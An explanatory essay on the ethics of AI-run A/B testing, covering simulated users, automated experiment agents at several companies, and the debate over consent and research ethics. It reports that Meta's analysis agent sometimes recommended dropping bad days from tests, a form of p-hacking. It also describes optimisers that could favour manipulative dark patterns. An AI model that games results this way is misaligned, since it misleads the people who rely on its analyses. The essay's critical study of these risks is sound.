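# The ethics of letting AI optimise user interfaces: experimentation, manipulation and user wellbeing

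## How software tests and changes its own interface

Online experimentation means showing different versions of a website or app to different users and comparing what they do. Companies use it to make decisions as small as the wording of a button and as large as the order of a news feed. *AGENT A/B* (Lu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Netflix, Amazon and other big technology firms run hundreds of these tests a year. For most of the practice's history, people designed and built the versions, read the results and picked the winner. AI systems now do a growing share of that work. The ethical question is whether a company may let software keep adjusting an interface to change what its users do, and within what limits.

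### The A/B test

The basic tool is the A/B test, a randomised experiment in which a company shows different versions of a product, called variants, to different users and compares their behaviour. For example, a company might test its existing sign-up page (variant A) against one with a shorter form (variant B) that a designer suspects would bring in more customers.

Software assigns each visitor to A or B at random and keeps a record so that returning visitors see the same page. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, on average, in everything except the page they see. If the company instead showed the short form only in December, or only to people on phones, a difference in sign-ups might come from the season or the phones.

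Before the test starts, the company also picks a metric, the number that will decide the matter. Here it is the share of visitors who finish signing up. Say 10,000 people visit, half to each page, and 10% complete page A while 12% complete page B. That is 500 sign-ups against 600. Could luck explain a gap of two percentage points? The standard error, which measures how much the gap would wobble if the company reran the same test many times, is

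√(0.10 × 0.90 / 5,000 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 5,000) ≈ 0.0063

or about 0.6 of a percentage point. The gap is more than three times that, so luck is a poor explanation. With 500 visitors instead of 10,000, the standard error would be 2.8 points and the same gap would tell the company almost nothing.

If B wins, the company releases it to everyone, usually in stages in case something breaks, and then tests the next idea against it.

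Statistical analysis takes up little of the time needed to test an interface change. Lu and colleagues interviewed six e-commerce practitioners who routinely managed tests on more than a million users, and who said it took three months to over a year to get from an idea to a decision. Teams had to win approval, build the feature before any outsider could try it, and then wait for available visitors, because tests that affect similar parts of a page can't run at the same time, and many of the ideas still failed.

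### What the tests measure

Engagement is how much people use a product, counted in minutes, clicks, visits or messages. The 45 minutes someone spends on a video app before bed is engagement. Churn is the share of users or subscribers who leave in a given period. If a music service has 1,000 subscribers on 1 March and 40 cancel by the end of the month, its monthly churn is 4%. Task completion is the share of users who finish a process the company has defined. If 200 people start buying a train ticket and 150 pay, task completion is 75%.

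A guardrail metric is a second measure that must not get worse while the main one goes up. A food delivery company trying to increase orders might also track refund requests, and hold back a new design that increases both.

Companies often cannot measure the outcome they care about soon enough to guide their decisions, so they use a proxy, a quantity that is easier to measure. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe this problem at YouTube in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*. YouTube's stated goal is long-term user satisfaction, which shows up only in sparse and noisy signals over days or weeks. The software that ranks videos therefore trains on quicker signals from each viewing session, and the engineers concede that a better score on a badly chosen signal can leave users less satisfied.

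Dark patterns and addictive design can both do well on these numbers. A dark pattern is an interface design that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make by deceiving, pressuring or obstructing them, such as a subscription that takes one click to start and a phone call to cancel. Addictive design means features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as endless scrolling or a streak, a counter that drops to zero when a user misses a day.

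### Bandit algorithms

In an A/B test, half the visitors get the worse page until the test ends. A bandit algorithm (named after the "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine) also starts with an even split, but it updates its estimate of each page as results come in and sends more visitors to whichever page is scoring better. It still sends a few visitors to the other page in case the early lead was luck.

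With the two sign-up pages above, an even split of 10,000 visitors gives about 1,100 completions. A bandit that has learned to send 95% of them to the better page gives about 1,190: 9,500 visitors at 12% make 1,140, and 500 visitors at 10% make 50. The most anyone could get is 1,200. (While the bandit is still learning, the figure lies somewhere in between.)

A bandit gives weaker evidence than an A/B test. Only 500 people saw page A, so the standard error of the gap rises from 0.6 to about 1.4 points, which makes a two-point difference less convincing. An A/B test is therefore better for finding out which page works, although a bandit is better for collecting sign-ups in the meantime. A bandit also has no separate release step, since the winning page ends up with the traffic. A "contextual" bandit also uses facts about each visitor, such as the device or the time of day, so it can settle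 on different pages for different people.

An optimiser is software that chooses, and sometimes writes, variants to raise a given metric. A bandit is a simple optimiser that can only choose between existing variants, so somebody has to write the two sign-up pages first.

### What language models add

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can create the versions of an interface to be tested. They produce working code for a page from a request in plain English, and can use the results of one test to propose the next change.

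*EvoGenUI-Bench* (Peng, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliably eight models could build and revise interfaces. Each of its 150 tasks began with a request for an interface and continued with four rounds of changes. Software ran every page in a browser, clicked through it and graded the result. The best model passed 74.9% of the steps but passed all five steps in only 37.3% of the tasks. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores are best read as a lower bound. The gap between them still matters because an optimiser that keeps revising one page does the same kind of work, and a revision that breaks an earlier feature would spoil the optimiser's test.

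When variants are easy to produce, it also becomes practical to give each person a different one, so a product may no longer have a single interface. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) tried this on a small scale, generating interfaces on the fly for 12 people. It compared pages made with no knowledge of the user, pages made from a profile the user had written, and pages that software picked using preferences it had learned by asking the user to choose between pairs of designs.

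Language models can also work as agents, using tools such as a browser or a code editor and taking many steps without a person prompting each one. Companies have used agents both to run experiments and to simulate the users in them.

### Simulated users

Lu and colleagues at Northeastern University, Pennsylvania State University and Amazon first released a system called AgentA/B in 2025. The experimenter supplies two working versions of a page and describes the target population. A language model then writes a persona for each simulated shopper, with demographic details and shopping habits, and the system gives each shopper a goal and one of the two pages. Each shopper works in its own browser session, where it reads a stripped-down version of the page, chooses an action (such as searching, clicking a filter or buying), checks the result and chooses again until it finishes or fails.

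The team used AI agents to test the filter panel to the left of Amazon's search results. One variant kept the full list of filters and the other hid the less relevant ones, with 500 agents on each. Agents made 403 purchases with the full list and 414 with the shorter one. A parallel test on two million human customers found a difference in the same direction.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Lu and colleagues call the difference statistically significant, but 403 and 414 out of 500 differ by less than one standard error, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. A single test also has only two possible directions, so the right one could be a lucky guess. The agents did not shop much like people either. Human customers averaged about 16 actions a session and searched more than six times, while agents on the same page took about six actions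 and searched once or twice.

A better check came from Shopify, whose software runs online shops. In *SimGym*, Li, Malik and colleagues (2026) studied 50 shops in 16 countries that had tested a new visual theme on real customers. For each shop, their system sorts records of past visits into five clusters by behaviour. A language model turns those records into buyer profiles, which score how price-sensitive the buyer is, how much they explore, and how much they care about luxury, performance or ethics. Each agent gets a profile and a product to look for. It browses the live shop using screenshots and the page's underlying structure, and keeps a memory of what it has done. The team sent 600 agents to each shop, ran every simulation twice, and measured how often agents added something to the basket.

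The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the real change in 77% of shops (95% confidence interval: 66% to 87%), compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The correlation between the sizes of the simulated and real changes was 0.55, so the simulation accounts for about 30% of the variation between shops. A run took around five minutes per shop, whereas a live test takes weeks.

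Most of this accuracy seems to come from the records of real customers. When Li and colleagues gave the agents only a shopping goal, without buyer profiles, they were right 44% of the time, and without memory they were right 42% of the time. The sample was also favourable, because the team excluded shops with too little traffic and tests affected by a sale or price change. It scored the results on one group of visitors, "skimmers", who make up about a quarter of all sessions and nearly two thirds of those where the visitor did not leave immediately.

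Amazon researchers got similar results with a different method. In *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, Benomar, Perelli and colleagues (2026) showed agents pictures of two designs and asked them to rate both. The agents picked the real winner in 75% of 20 tests on clicks and 80% of 20 tests on subscriptions. The team had started with more than 90 tests and dropped those whose real outcome was unclear. An earlier system, SimAB, had matched the outcome of 67% of 47 tests. When the agents saw only one design at a time, as a real visitor does, their accuracy fell to between 40% and 45%, so they seem to be better at comparing designs than at standing in for customers.

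Other researchers doubt that simulated users are a sound basis for testing interfaces. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) used them to re-run twelve real studies of where people first click on a page, and concluded that they cannot replace observation of humans. Giving the models personas made only a superficial difference. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) points out that two simulated users who start with the same persona can become different people when shown different variants, so the test loses the comparable groups that random assignment is meant to provide.

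On tests with a clear answer, the better simulations predict the direction of the result correctly roughly three times in four. That is accurate enough to discard weak ideas early but not to replace live tests, and the teams that built these systems present them as a filter to use beforehand. Li and colleagues also suggest putting their system inside an automatic loop that proposes and screens new designs, though they warn that such a loop could reinforce manipulative ones.

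### How far companies had automated the cycle by late 2026

The cycle runs with the least human supervision in recommendation systems, which select the videos or products that appear on the screen. Selecting content differs from laying out a page, but recommendations make up most of what someone sees when scrolling a feed.

At YouTube, Wang and colleagues run two agents built on Google's Gemini models. One proposes changes to the ranking software, writes the code and tests it on past data. Once a day, the other ranks the candidates, gives the best of them live traffic, collects the results and stops the unsuccessful experiments. Engineers supply the first research idea and review the final metrics. The number of experiments rose from between one and ten a week to on the order of 100. Most individual gains are under 0.1% on YouTube-wide metrics, but on average they beat 64% of the changes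 launched on the same part of the site in the previous six months. One agent also rewrote the reward, the proxy that defines success for the ranking software, by adding a signal for whether the user is actively engaging with the site.

*AgentX* (AgentX Team, 2026) reports a three-week deployment at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, in which three automated workers produced 374 ideas to test. Of these, 106 passed review, 100 reached live testing and 10 performed well enough to launch. The launches in the main feed raised time spent in the app by a cumulative 0.561%. An engineer's idea was about twice as likely to succeed, but each automated worker ran about 12 experiments at once, compared with 1.5 for an engineer. The most common reason for rejecting an idea was that another experiment was already using the setting it needed. Only 1.2% of rejections were due to a weak hypothesis, a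 likely null result or a risk to a guardrail.

Guardrails at Kuaishou bend. Severe damage to one blocks a launch, while moderate damage sends the change to a person, who can let it through if the gain is large enough. A second system at the company puts the trade-off into a formula. Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A/B Agent*, score each variant as

U = Σ wⱼΔyⱼ − λ Σ wₖ max(0, −Δyₖ)

The first sum adds the changes (Δy) in the core metrics, each weighted by its importance (w) and discounted if the data are noisy. The second lowers the score when a guardrail metric falls but ignores any rise, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A big enough gain in sales can therefore outweigh a guardrail loss in the score, though a separate check before launch treats guardrails as hard limits. The guardrails were watch time, live-stream sales, and total sales and orders on the platform.

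This system tuned product recommendations over five rounds in eight days, each on 10% of live traffic, and raised sales by 4.8%. Human experts had taken ten rounds and 14 days to raise them by 2.7%. The confidence intervals overlap (2.4% to 7.3% for the system, −0.2% to 5.6% for the experts), so the evidence that the system was faster is stronger than the evidence that it raised sales more. People could stop a strategy that put the wider system at risk, but they did not edit the strategies or judge their benefits.

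*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, describes an agent built at Meta that helps employees with their experiments but leaves the launch decision to them. The team had hoped for automated decisions and even automatically generated variants. Employees mostly wanted to look things up, and 45% of requests just fetch results. The language model chooses which analysis to run, but ordinary code calculates every number in the reports, because a model that makes up figures would be useless for this work.

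Even so, the agent could be too obliging. In a number of sessions it recommended dropping the days on which a test had gone badly. This is a form of p-hacking, which means searching through data until something looks significant. Analysts used to have limited time for such searches, but each extra look now takes seconds. Meta audits completed sessions for p-hacking. The problem would be worse in a system that automatically launches the winning version, because nobody would be there to question the missing days.

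Sengupta, S I and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, had one agent propose explanations for why some web forms attract more sign-ups, while a second tested them against existing data. The agents predicted that horizontally centred forms with a soft shadow would convert visitors 3.8 times as well. A Fortune 500 consumer brand then split its page traffic evenly between its usual form and the new design. The usual form brought in 3,400 sign-ups and the new one 15,100, or 4.4 times as many. That effect is enormous next to YouTube's hundredths of a percent, but it may be due as much to flaws in the old form as to the quality of the new one. The design also combined centring with a shadow, so the test cannot show which caused the increase, though this hardly matters to a company that only wants more sign-ups.

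## The view that testing on users is ordinary product improvement

Companies change their products all the time without asking anyone. When a supermarket moves the bread or a newspaper redesigns its front page, customers don't expect to be asked for consent. Defenders of continuous testing see an A/B test as the same sort of change made with more care, because the company checks whether it worked.

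### The A/B illusion

Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and legal scholar, makes the central argument for this view. She named the "A/B illusion" in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015) and discussed it again in a chapter of *The Cambridge Handbook of Consumer Privacy* (2018), edited by Selinger, Polonetsky and Tene.

Her example is a chief executive who worries that some employees save too little for retirement, even though the company tops up whatever they put in. The executive suspects that a letter showing what colleagues of the same age save would prompt them to save more. She could send the new letter to everyone or stick with the old one, and nobody would insist that she ask for consent. But if savings then rose or fell, she wouldn't know whether the letter was the reason. Alternatively, she could send each letter to a random half of the staff and find out. To be more troubled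 by the test than by the untested letter is what Meyer calls the A/B illusion. Her argument runs roughly like this:

1. The company may give version A to everyone without asking, and it may do the same with version B.
2. Nobody has good evidence that one version is worse for people than the other.
3. In a test everyone gets A or B, so nobody gets anything that the company couldn't have given them anyway.
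4. The test shows which version works better, and a launch to everyone doesn't.
5. So the test is at least as acceptable as the launch, and usually better.

Pearson Education, which makes teaching software, drew public criticism when the media reported that it had randomly assigned schools to software that showed students one of two kinds of encouraging message, or none. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, point out that, as far as they know, nobody had complained about the earlier software, which had no such messages. The students who saw no messages attempted more problems, so adding messages for everyone on a hunch would have made the product worse.

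Someone who dislikes the test but not the launch, though, could resolve the inconsistency either by worrying less about tests or by worrying more about untested launches. Meyer and colleagues accept that it is often reasonable to demand consent before anyone imposes an untested policy. Unlike launches, tests also tend to require that people not be told about them. The chief executive can announce a new letter to the whole staff, but if she tells them she is comparing two letters, they may respond differently.

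### Do people object to experiments, or to what is in them?

Meyer and colleagues ran 16 studies with 5,873 people, most recruited online and some of them clinicians at a US health system. Each person read about a single decision and rated how appropriate it was from 1 to 5. In the first study (413 people), a hospital director wanted doctors to follow a safety checklist when inserting catheters. Some participants read that the director had it printed on doctors' badges, others that the director put it on posters, and the rest that the director ran an experiment comparing the two. The average rating was 3.93 for the badges, 4.35 for the posters and 2.74 for the experiment.

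The same pattern appeared in eight of the nine kinds of decision the researchers tested (basic income was the exception), and clinicians reacted much like everyone else. In four studies the team analysed people's comments. About 18% of those who had read about an experiment complained about missing consent or notice, compared with fewer than 1% of those who had read about a policy, although neither kind of story mentioned consent.

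In *Critical Condition*, Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019) reached the opposite conclusion. In six studies, participants judged either a change in company policy or an experiment testing it. When people accepted all the policies, they also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. When they rejected a policy, they also rejected the experiment, but less strongly than the policy itself.

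In *Why do people hate corporate experiments?*, an interview with the Spanish business school Esade, Simonsohn says people don't mind an employer testing a €5 payment to staff for going to the gym against no payment, because they don't mind the payment itself. If the test includes a fine for not going, they object to it because they object to the fine.

The findings conflict partly because the two teams compared the experiment with different things. Meyer and colleagues compared it with the average rating of each policy. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, explain how that comparison can mislead, using a test of a dairy dessert against a peanut dessert. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, 30% will object to each dessert but 60% will object to the test, even if none of them dislikes experiments. The retirement scenario in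 Meyer and colleagues' data looks a lot like this, since 19.4% of participants objected to each policy and 36.8% to the experiment.

Each of those participants had rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues had to estimate what the same person would have thought of both policies. They asked 99 new people to rate both, used the correlation between those ratings to pair up the original participants, and took the lower rating in each pair. Across seven of the nine scenarios, the experiment's average rating was 3.48 and the lower-rated policy's was 3.44, so the aversion disappeared. They criticised the design of the other two scenarios, which were medical, rather than re-analysing them. In one of these, the doctor seems unsure how to treat patients and may be running an illegal trial, but only in the version with the experiment.

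Meyer's group then tested the point directly in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020), in which 1,955 people rated both policies and the experiment. In four of five scenarios the experiment scored lower, on average, than each person's own least favourite policy. One was the retirement scenario, where the experiment averaged 3.36 and the less popular policy 3.77. This counts against the re-analysis, which had found no aversion there. But opinion was divided, with 44% of participants ranking the experiment as the worst of the three options and 37% ranking it as the best. About a quarter (24%) showed the purest form of the A/B illusion, objecting to the experiment but to neither policy.

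Later replications haven't ended the dispute. Mažar and colleagues (2023), in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, ran one direct replication and six looser ones with 5,200 people in total, varying the wording, country and recruitment method. They found too little evidence to establish a common pattern. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the direct replication reproduced the effect perfectly, and that the other six changed so many things at once that nobody could tell which change mattered.

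Vogt, Heck and colleagues (2024), in *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, surveyed 2,909 laypeople and 2,149 clinicians during the Covid-19 pandemic. Depending on the scenario, 28% to 57% rated the experiment below their least favourite of the options it compared, and 6% to 35% rated it above their favourite. Aversion was weakest for trials of new Covid-19 drugs and vaccines, perhaps because few people thought experts already knew the answer.

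Some people, then, do seem to dislike experiments as such, at least in medicine. The studies by Mislavsky and colleagues are more relevant to websites and apps because the researchers asked about companies (in one study they registered in 2018, they asked whether it was okay for Amazon to do this). In these studies, people's reactions to a test depended on its worst version. That is good news for a company whose versions are all acceptable, but whether they are acceptable still has to be checked.

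### When nobody has checked the versions

Simonsohn advises companies to make sure that people would accept every policy in a test if it were introduced without the test, and to survey users when in doubt. Someone comparing two savings letters can do this in an afternoon. An optimiser may try thousands of variants, and Meyer's argument covers only those the company could acceptably have given to everyone.

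Suppose an optimiser writes 10,000 versions of a cancellation page and 1% of them are misleading. A reviewer who catches 95% of the misleading pages still lets five through. If misleading pages are also better at preventing cancellations than the 9,900 honest ones, a bandit algorithm will send those five more and more visitors, so more people will see them than if the pages were shown at random.

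A defender can reply that a misleading page would be just as wrong if a designer had launched it to everyone, so the fault lies with the page, not the test. That seems right to the extent that testing a page is no worse than launching it. But the reply doesn't help a company that leaves an optimiser to run by itself, because somebody has to know what is on a page before they can say it would be fine to show it to everyone.

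The argument also assumes that the company learns something from the test. The chief executive finds out which letter works and can then send it to all her staff, so the people in the test share the benefit. An optimiser that settles on different pages for different users can raise its metric without anyone learning why, and there may be no single better version to give everyone.

### Bad guesses, hidden harms and small changes

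A more practical argument for testing is that people who design and sell products are often wrong about what will work. Meyer's handbook chapter describes how Greg Linden, an early Amazon engineer, wanted to recommend extra products based on what was in a customer's basket. A senior vice president thought this would distract people from paying and forbade him to work on it. Linden tested it anyway, and it won by a wide margin. At JoAnn.com, a site selling sewing machines, the finance chief thought it was a waste to offer 10% off to people who bought two machines, since hardly anyone needs two. The offer raised the share of visitors who bought by 70%, because members of sewing groups paired up. AI systems are often wrong too. Most of the machine-generated ideas that Kuaishou tested live weren't good enough to launch.

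But a test corrects a company's guesses only about what it measures. Amazon and JoAnn.com both measured sales, which may not reflect what people want. Meyer herself gives an example that is awkward for this view. Gary Loveman, who ran the casino company Caesars, guessed that gamblers wouldn't notice if slot machines kept 7% of their money instead of 5%, since he calculated that it would take about 40 hours of play to be confident of the difference. He ran a sound experiment, putting both kinds of machine on the casino floor and keeping them otherwise identical. Customers used them equally often, and the 7% machines made 40% more gross profit. Caesars then moved all its machines to 7%, so customers lost more money. Meyer doesn't claim that a 7% take is unethical, or that testing it made it so, but she concedes that not all testing serves customers equally well.

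Testing can also catch harmful changes early. If a company tries a new checkout page on 5% of its customers and payments fail, it inconveniences far fewer people than if it had launched the page to everyone. Meyer extends this reasoning to psychological harm, arguing that Facebook's study of whether moods spread through its news feed was defensible as a way to settle conflicting evidence about how the feed affected people.

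She makes a similar case for the dating site OkCupid, which advertised a matching algorithm. Couples with high scores exchanged more messages, but the company didn't know whether the algorithm had spotted real compatibility or people tried harder because the site had told them they were compatible. So it told some poor matches that they were good ones, and some good matches that they were poor ones. The algorithm did predict who would talk more, but being told they were a good match predicted it slightly better. Meyer thinks it was better to find this out than to go on selling an algorithm that nobody had checked. Dietvorst and colleagues cite the same test as one that people objected to because it involved lying to customers. The disagreement is about whether one of the versions was acceptable. The A/B argument can't settle that, because it depends on both versions being acceptable.

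Even a careful test catches only the harms the company looks for. The guardrails in one of Kuaishou's systems tracked only viewing and sales, so a version that led people to buy things they later regretted could have passed them all.

Defenders add that most tests are trivial. By Meyer's figures, Google was running more than 10,000 experiments a year by 2016, and a user of Microsoft's Bing was in about 15 on any given day. Asking for consent to each would make the service unusable, and few people would care about the answer. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* (2022) agrees that the risk is usually minimal, because most tests compare messages or formats. It also warns researchers to take more care with sensitive topics and anything deceptive or manipulative, since users don't consent and rarely know about the test.

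This is a fair argument against reviewing every change of button colour as strictly as a medical trial. It is weaker as a defence of the whole process, because small changes add up. A hundred changes that each raise time spent on an app by 0.1% together raise it by about 10.5%. A company that reviews each change separately could approve all hundred without anyone deciding that people should spend a tenth more time on the app.

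### The freedom to leave

Finally, nobody has to use the product. Meyer argues that a company may set fixed conditions that customers must accept or go without the service, as long as those conditions aren't unconscionable. She thinks agreeing to routine quality testing easily meets that standard. She is more worried about companies that experiment on their own employees, who can't leave as easily.

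She also sees that this has limits, because customers have nowhere to go if a company has a monopoly on something important or if all its rivals run tests too. In slides for a 2019 talk, she lists businesses alongside schools and governments as organisations with "captive audiences", and argues that such organisations often have a duty to experiment. They may well have one, but if their customers are captive, the freedom to leave doesn't protect them.

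People also can't leave over something they don't notice. The gamblers at Caesars were free to go to another casino, but they would have needed around 40 hours at the machines to find a reason to leave. Online, each user usually sees only one version, so they have nothing to compare it with.

The freedom to leave protects users least when the metric is churn. An optimiser told to reduce cancellations will try different ways of keeping people subscribed, and some of these, such as hiding the cancel button or adding a page of warnings, work by making it harder to leave. Low churn could then mean that people are happy or that they can't work out how to cancel, and the company couldn't tell which from its own numbers.

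Meyer's case rests on more than this freedom. Companies can seldom ask for consent to each test, and customers often have little chance of finding a business that doesn't run tests. She therefore recommends that someone other than the person who most wants to run an experiment review it first.

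## The view that users are research subjects who are owed protection

A psychologist at an American university who wants to test whether gloomy news makes people gloomier has to submit the plan to an ethics committee and normally get the participants' consent. A company can run much the same study on its own users without doing either. Critics of corporate testing think that this difference is unjustified and that users deserve at least some of the protection given to volunteers in university studies.

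### What research ethics requires

The rules grew out of abuses. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the trials of doctors who had experimented on prisoners in concentration camps. In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service tracked syphilis in Black men for four decades and left them untreated even after penicillin became available. A 1974 law created a national commission on research ethics, which issued the Belmont Report in 1979. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) keeps the report online as *Read the Belmont Report*.

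This view rests on three principles. Respect for persons means letting people make their own decisions and protecting those who can't, such as young children. In most research this requires informed consent, which means that people take part voluntarily and know enough about the study to decide. Beneficence means avoiding harm, maximising likely benefits and minimising risks. Justice concerns who carries the burdens of research and who gains from it. Testing a drug only on prisoners and then selling it to everyone else would be unjust, even if each prisoner had agreed.

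A committee called an institutional review board checks a study against these principles before it begins. The main US regulation, the Common Rule (Code of Federal Regulations, *Protection of Human Subjects*, 2021), requires the board to have at least five members, including someone from outside the institution and someone who isn't mainly a scientist. Researchers need the board's approval before they change an approved study, unless the change removes an immediate danger. The board can waive consent if the risk is minimal and the study would be impracticable without the waiver.

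### Why the rules miss most product tests

Most A/B tests fall outside the Common Rule for two reasons. The rule covers research that a federal department conducts, funds or regulates, which usually excludes a company paying for tests on its own website. It also defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge", and a company comparing two sign-up pages only wants to know which one works on its site.

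The Belmont Report contrasts research with "practice", which it defines as something done solely for the well-being of a patient or client, with a reasonable expectation of success. This is why a doctor can change someone's prescription without asking a committee. A test meant to raise revenue falls outside the report's definition of research, and it isn't practice either, because it isn't done solely for the user's benefit.

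*Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology* (Mollen, 2024) argues that this gap invites regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging an activity so that the weakest rules apply to it. If a university and a company work together, the company can collect the data without review, and the university can then analyse it as "existing" data that its own board has no reason to examine. Mollen gives the example of a study by Facebook and Cornell University, but doesn't suggest that the Cornell researchers set out to avoid review.

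### The Facebook emotion study

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people to see whether emotions spread between friends online. Adam Kramer of Facebook and Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock of Cornell published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014).

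Software labelled a post positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a standard list. One experiment hid some of the positive posts written by a user's friends, and a parallel one hid some of the negative posts. Depending on the user, each emotional post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out whenever the feed loaded. An omitted post stayed on the friend's own page and could appear the next time the feed loaded.

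Each experiment had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random. The experiments needed separate controls because 46.8% of posts contained a positive word and only 22.4% a negative one. Hiding a tenth of the positive posts therefore removes about 4.7% of a feed, compared with about 2.2% for the negative posts.

About 155,000 people in each group posted something that week. When users saw fewer positive posts, positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points as a share of what they wrote, or one word in a thousand, and negative words rose by 0.04 points. When they saw fewer negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. The largest standardised effect (Cohen's d) was 0.02, and psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small. Kramer and colleagues argued in their paper that small effects add up on a site this size, and that even the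 weakest one they found would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013.

The change in how much people wrote was larger. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words, compared with 0.3% fewer for users who saw fewer negative posts. An optimiser set to increase posting could learn to keep cheerful posts in the feed, which would manage the emotional tone of what people read even though nobody had asked for that.

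The study counted words and didn't ask users how they felt, so it doesn't show whether anyone felt worse. Users' posts averaged about 5% positive words, so a drop of 0.1 percentage points could mean that everyone changed very slightly, or that one person in 25 halved their positive words and the rest didn't change. Anyone who used Facebook in English was eligible, and the paper mentions no screening for age or mental health.

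Kramer and colleagues wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened an account. According to a Forbes headline collected in Laboratorium's *the facebook emotional manipulation study source* (2014), Facebook only got permission for "research" four months after the experiment. Even if the policy had mentioned research, users would have learned nothing from it about this study, and it gave them no way to decline.

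Cornell's review board decided that the project fell outside its remit because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. In a statement quoted in Relias Media's *Special Report*, the university said that Hancock and Guillory had joined the initial discussions, analysed the results and helped prepare the paper, but had neither collected data nor had access to user data. But the paper credits all three authors with designing the research. If that is right, the Cornell researchers helped plan an experiment that their university's board did not review.

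The journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, responded in July 2014 with *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. Verma accepted that Facebook had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, but called it a matter of concern that the company may not have fully respected the principles of consent and the chance to opt out. The journal did not retract the paper. Kramer said that the goal had been to improve the service and never to upset anyone. On 2 October Facebook announced a new research policy, which the New York Times reported as a promise of deeper review, while Mashable reported that legal experts were unimpressed.

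Michelle Meyer argued at the time that a review board could legitimately have approved the study, which seems plausible if the board had waived consent. But an independent reviewer would at least have had to ask about teenagers, about users who were already depressed, and about whether to tell participants afterwards.

A few weeks later, OkCupid's co-founder Christian Rudder published a post called "We Experiment On Human Beings!" The dating site's test with false compatibility scores was smaller than Facebook's but fits research ethics less well, because OkCupid told people things it believed to be untrue, while Facebook left posts out. The Common Rule exempts brief, harmless behavioural studies of adults who agree to take part, but studies that deceive participants qualify only if the participants agreed beforehand to be misled. OkCupid's users had not agreed to this, although the site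 told them about the test later.

### Medical ethics for A/B tests

Mollen's sources include a framework for A/B testing that Polonioli and colleagues published in the journal *Minds and Machines* in 2023. They take four principles from medical ethics (autonomy, fairness, avoiding harm and doing good) and ask companies to go beyond what the law requires.

On autonomy, they regard acceptance of terms of service as weak consent, since most people never read the terms. On fairness, they adapt the medical idea of equipoise, under which a doctor may assign patients to treatments at random only while it is uncertain which treatment is better. Applied strictly, this would rule out many A/B tests, so they loosen it and consider a test unfair when there is already clear evidence that one version is better for people. They also want results checked for separate groups, since an average gain can hide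 a loss for a minority.

To avoid harm, they want companies to keep children and other vulnerable people out of tests. That is harder online than in a clinic, because a company can't exclude people with depression without first working out who has it, which would itself be intrusive. Even if vulnerable people were left out of tests, they would still receive whichever version won. Doing good is the least demanding of the four duties, and requires companies only to take some interest in whether users benefit.

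Polonioli and colleagues worry more about tests that change the algorithms behind a page than about tests that change its appearance, because users can't see algorithmic changes. They also distinguish adjusting a system's settings from giving it a new goal. Switching a feed from predicting "likes" to predicting how many years someone will stay on the platform could change the whole experience, while adjusting a setting usually changes the existing benefits and harms only slightly.

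An automated optimiser blurs that last distinction. Thousands of small adjustments can add up to a large change in a product, and some systems now change the goal too. For example, one of YouTube's agents added a new signal to the reward used to train the platform's ranking software.

### When software picks the treatments

In *Exploring or Exploiting?* (2016), Sarah Bird, Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Fernando Diaz and Hanna Wallach, then at Microsoft, were early to raise the issue of systems that experiment on people autonomously. They argued that controversies such as Facebook's had drawn attention to experiments in general, but that the particular risks of autonomous experiments had received too little, even though companies were already trying the technique on a massive scale. They considered the matter urgent because such systems might be used in transport and healthcare, which people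 can't easily do without.

They applied the Belmont principles directly: protect users' autonomy, minimise their risk and distribute the risk fairly. They also warned that some common remedies are hard to apply to autonomous experiments. Research ethics relies on a plan that somebody can read before the study starts, and an autonomous experiment may not have one.

A conventional study begins with a hypothesis, such as "a shorter form will bring more sign-ups". A review board can use it to see what the researchers intend to do and why, and participants can use it to decide whether they mind. A bandit algorithm has no hypothesis beyond the assumption that one of its options will score better than the others. Agents built on language models often write one down, so the lack of a hypothesis is a bigger problem with simple optimisers than with these newer ones. But a written hypothesis can be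 wrong about why a variant works. A page might raise sales because it confuses people, while the agent records the cleaner layout as the reason.

There may also be no experimenter in the usual sense. An engineer picks the metric, another team runs the software, and the software selects what each person sees. The company is still responsible for the result and can name an employee to answer for it, but that employee may never have seen the variant and so couldn't have judged whether it was safe. Under the Common Rule, a new treatment in an approved study needs approval first. A review board could approve a bandit algorithm that switches between two fixed pages by treating the switching rule as part of the plan. For an optimiser that writes a hundred new pages overnight, the board would have to approve the limits within which the software writes them.

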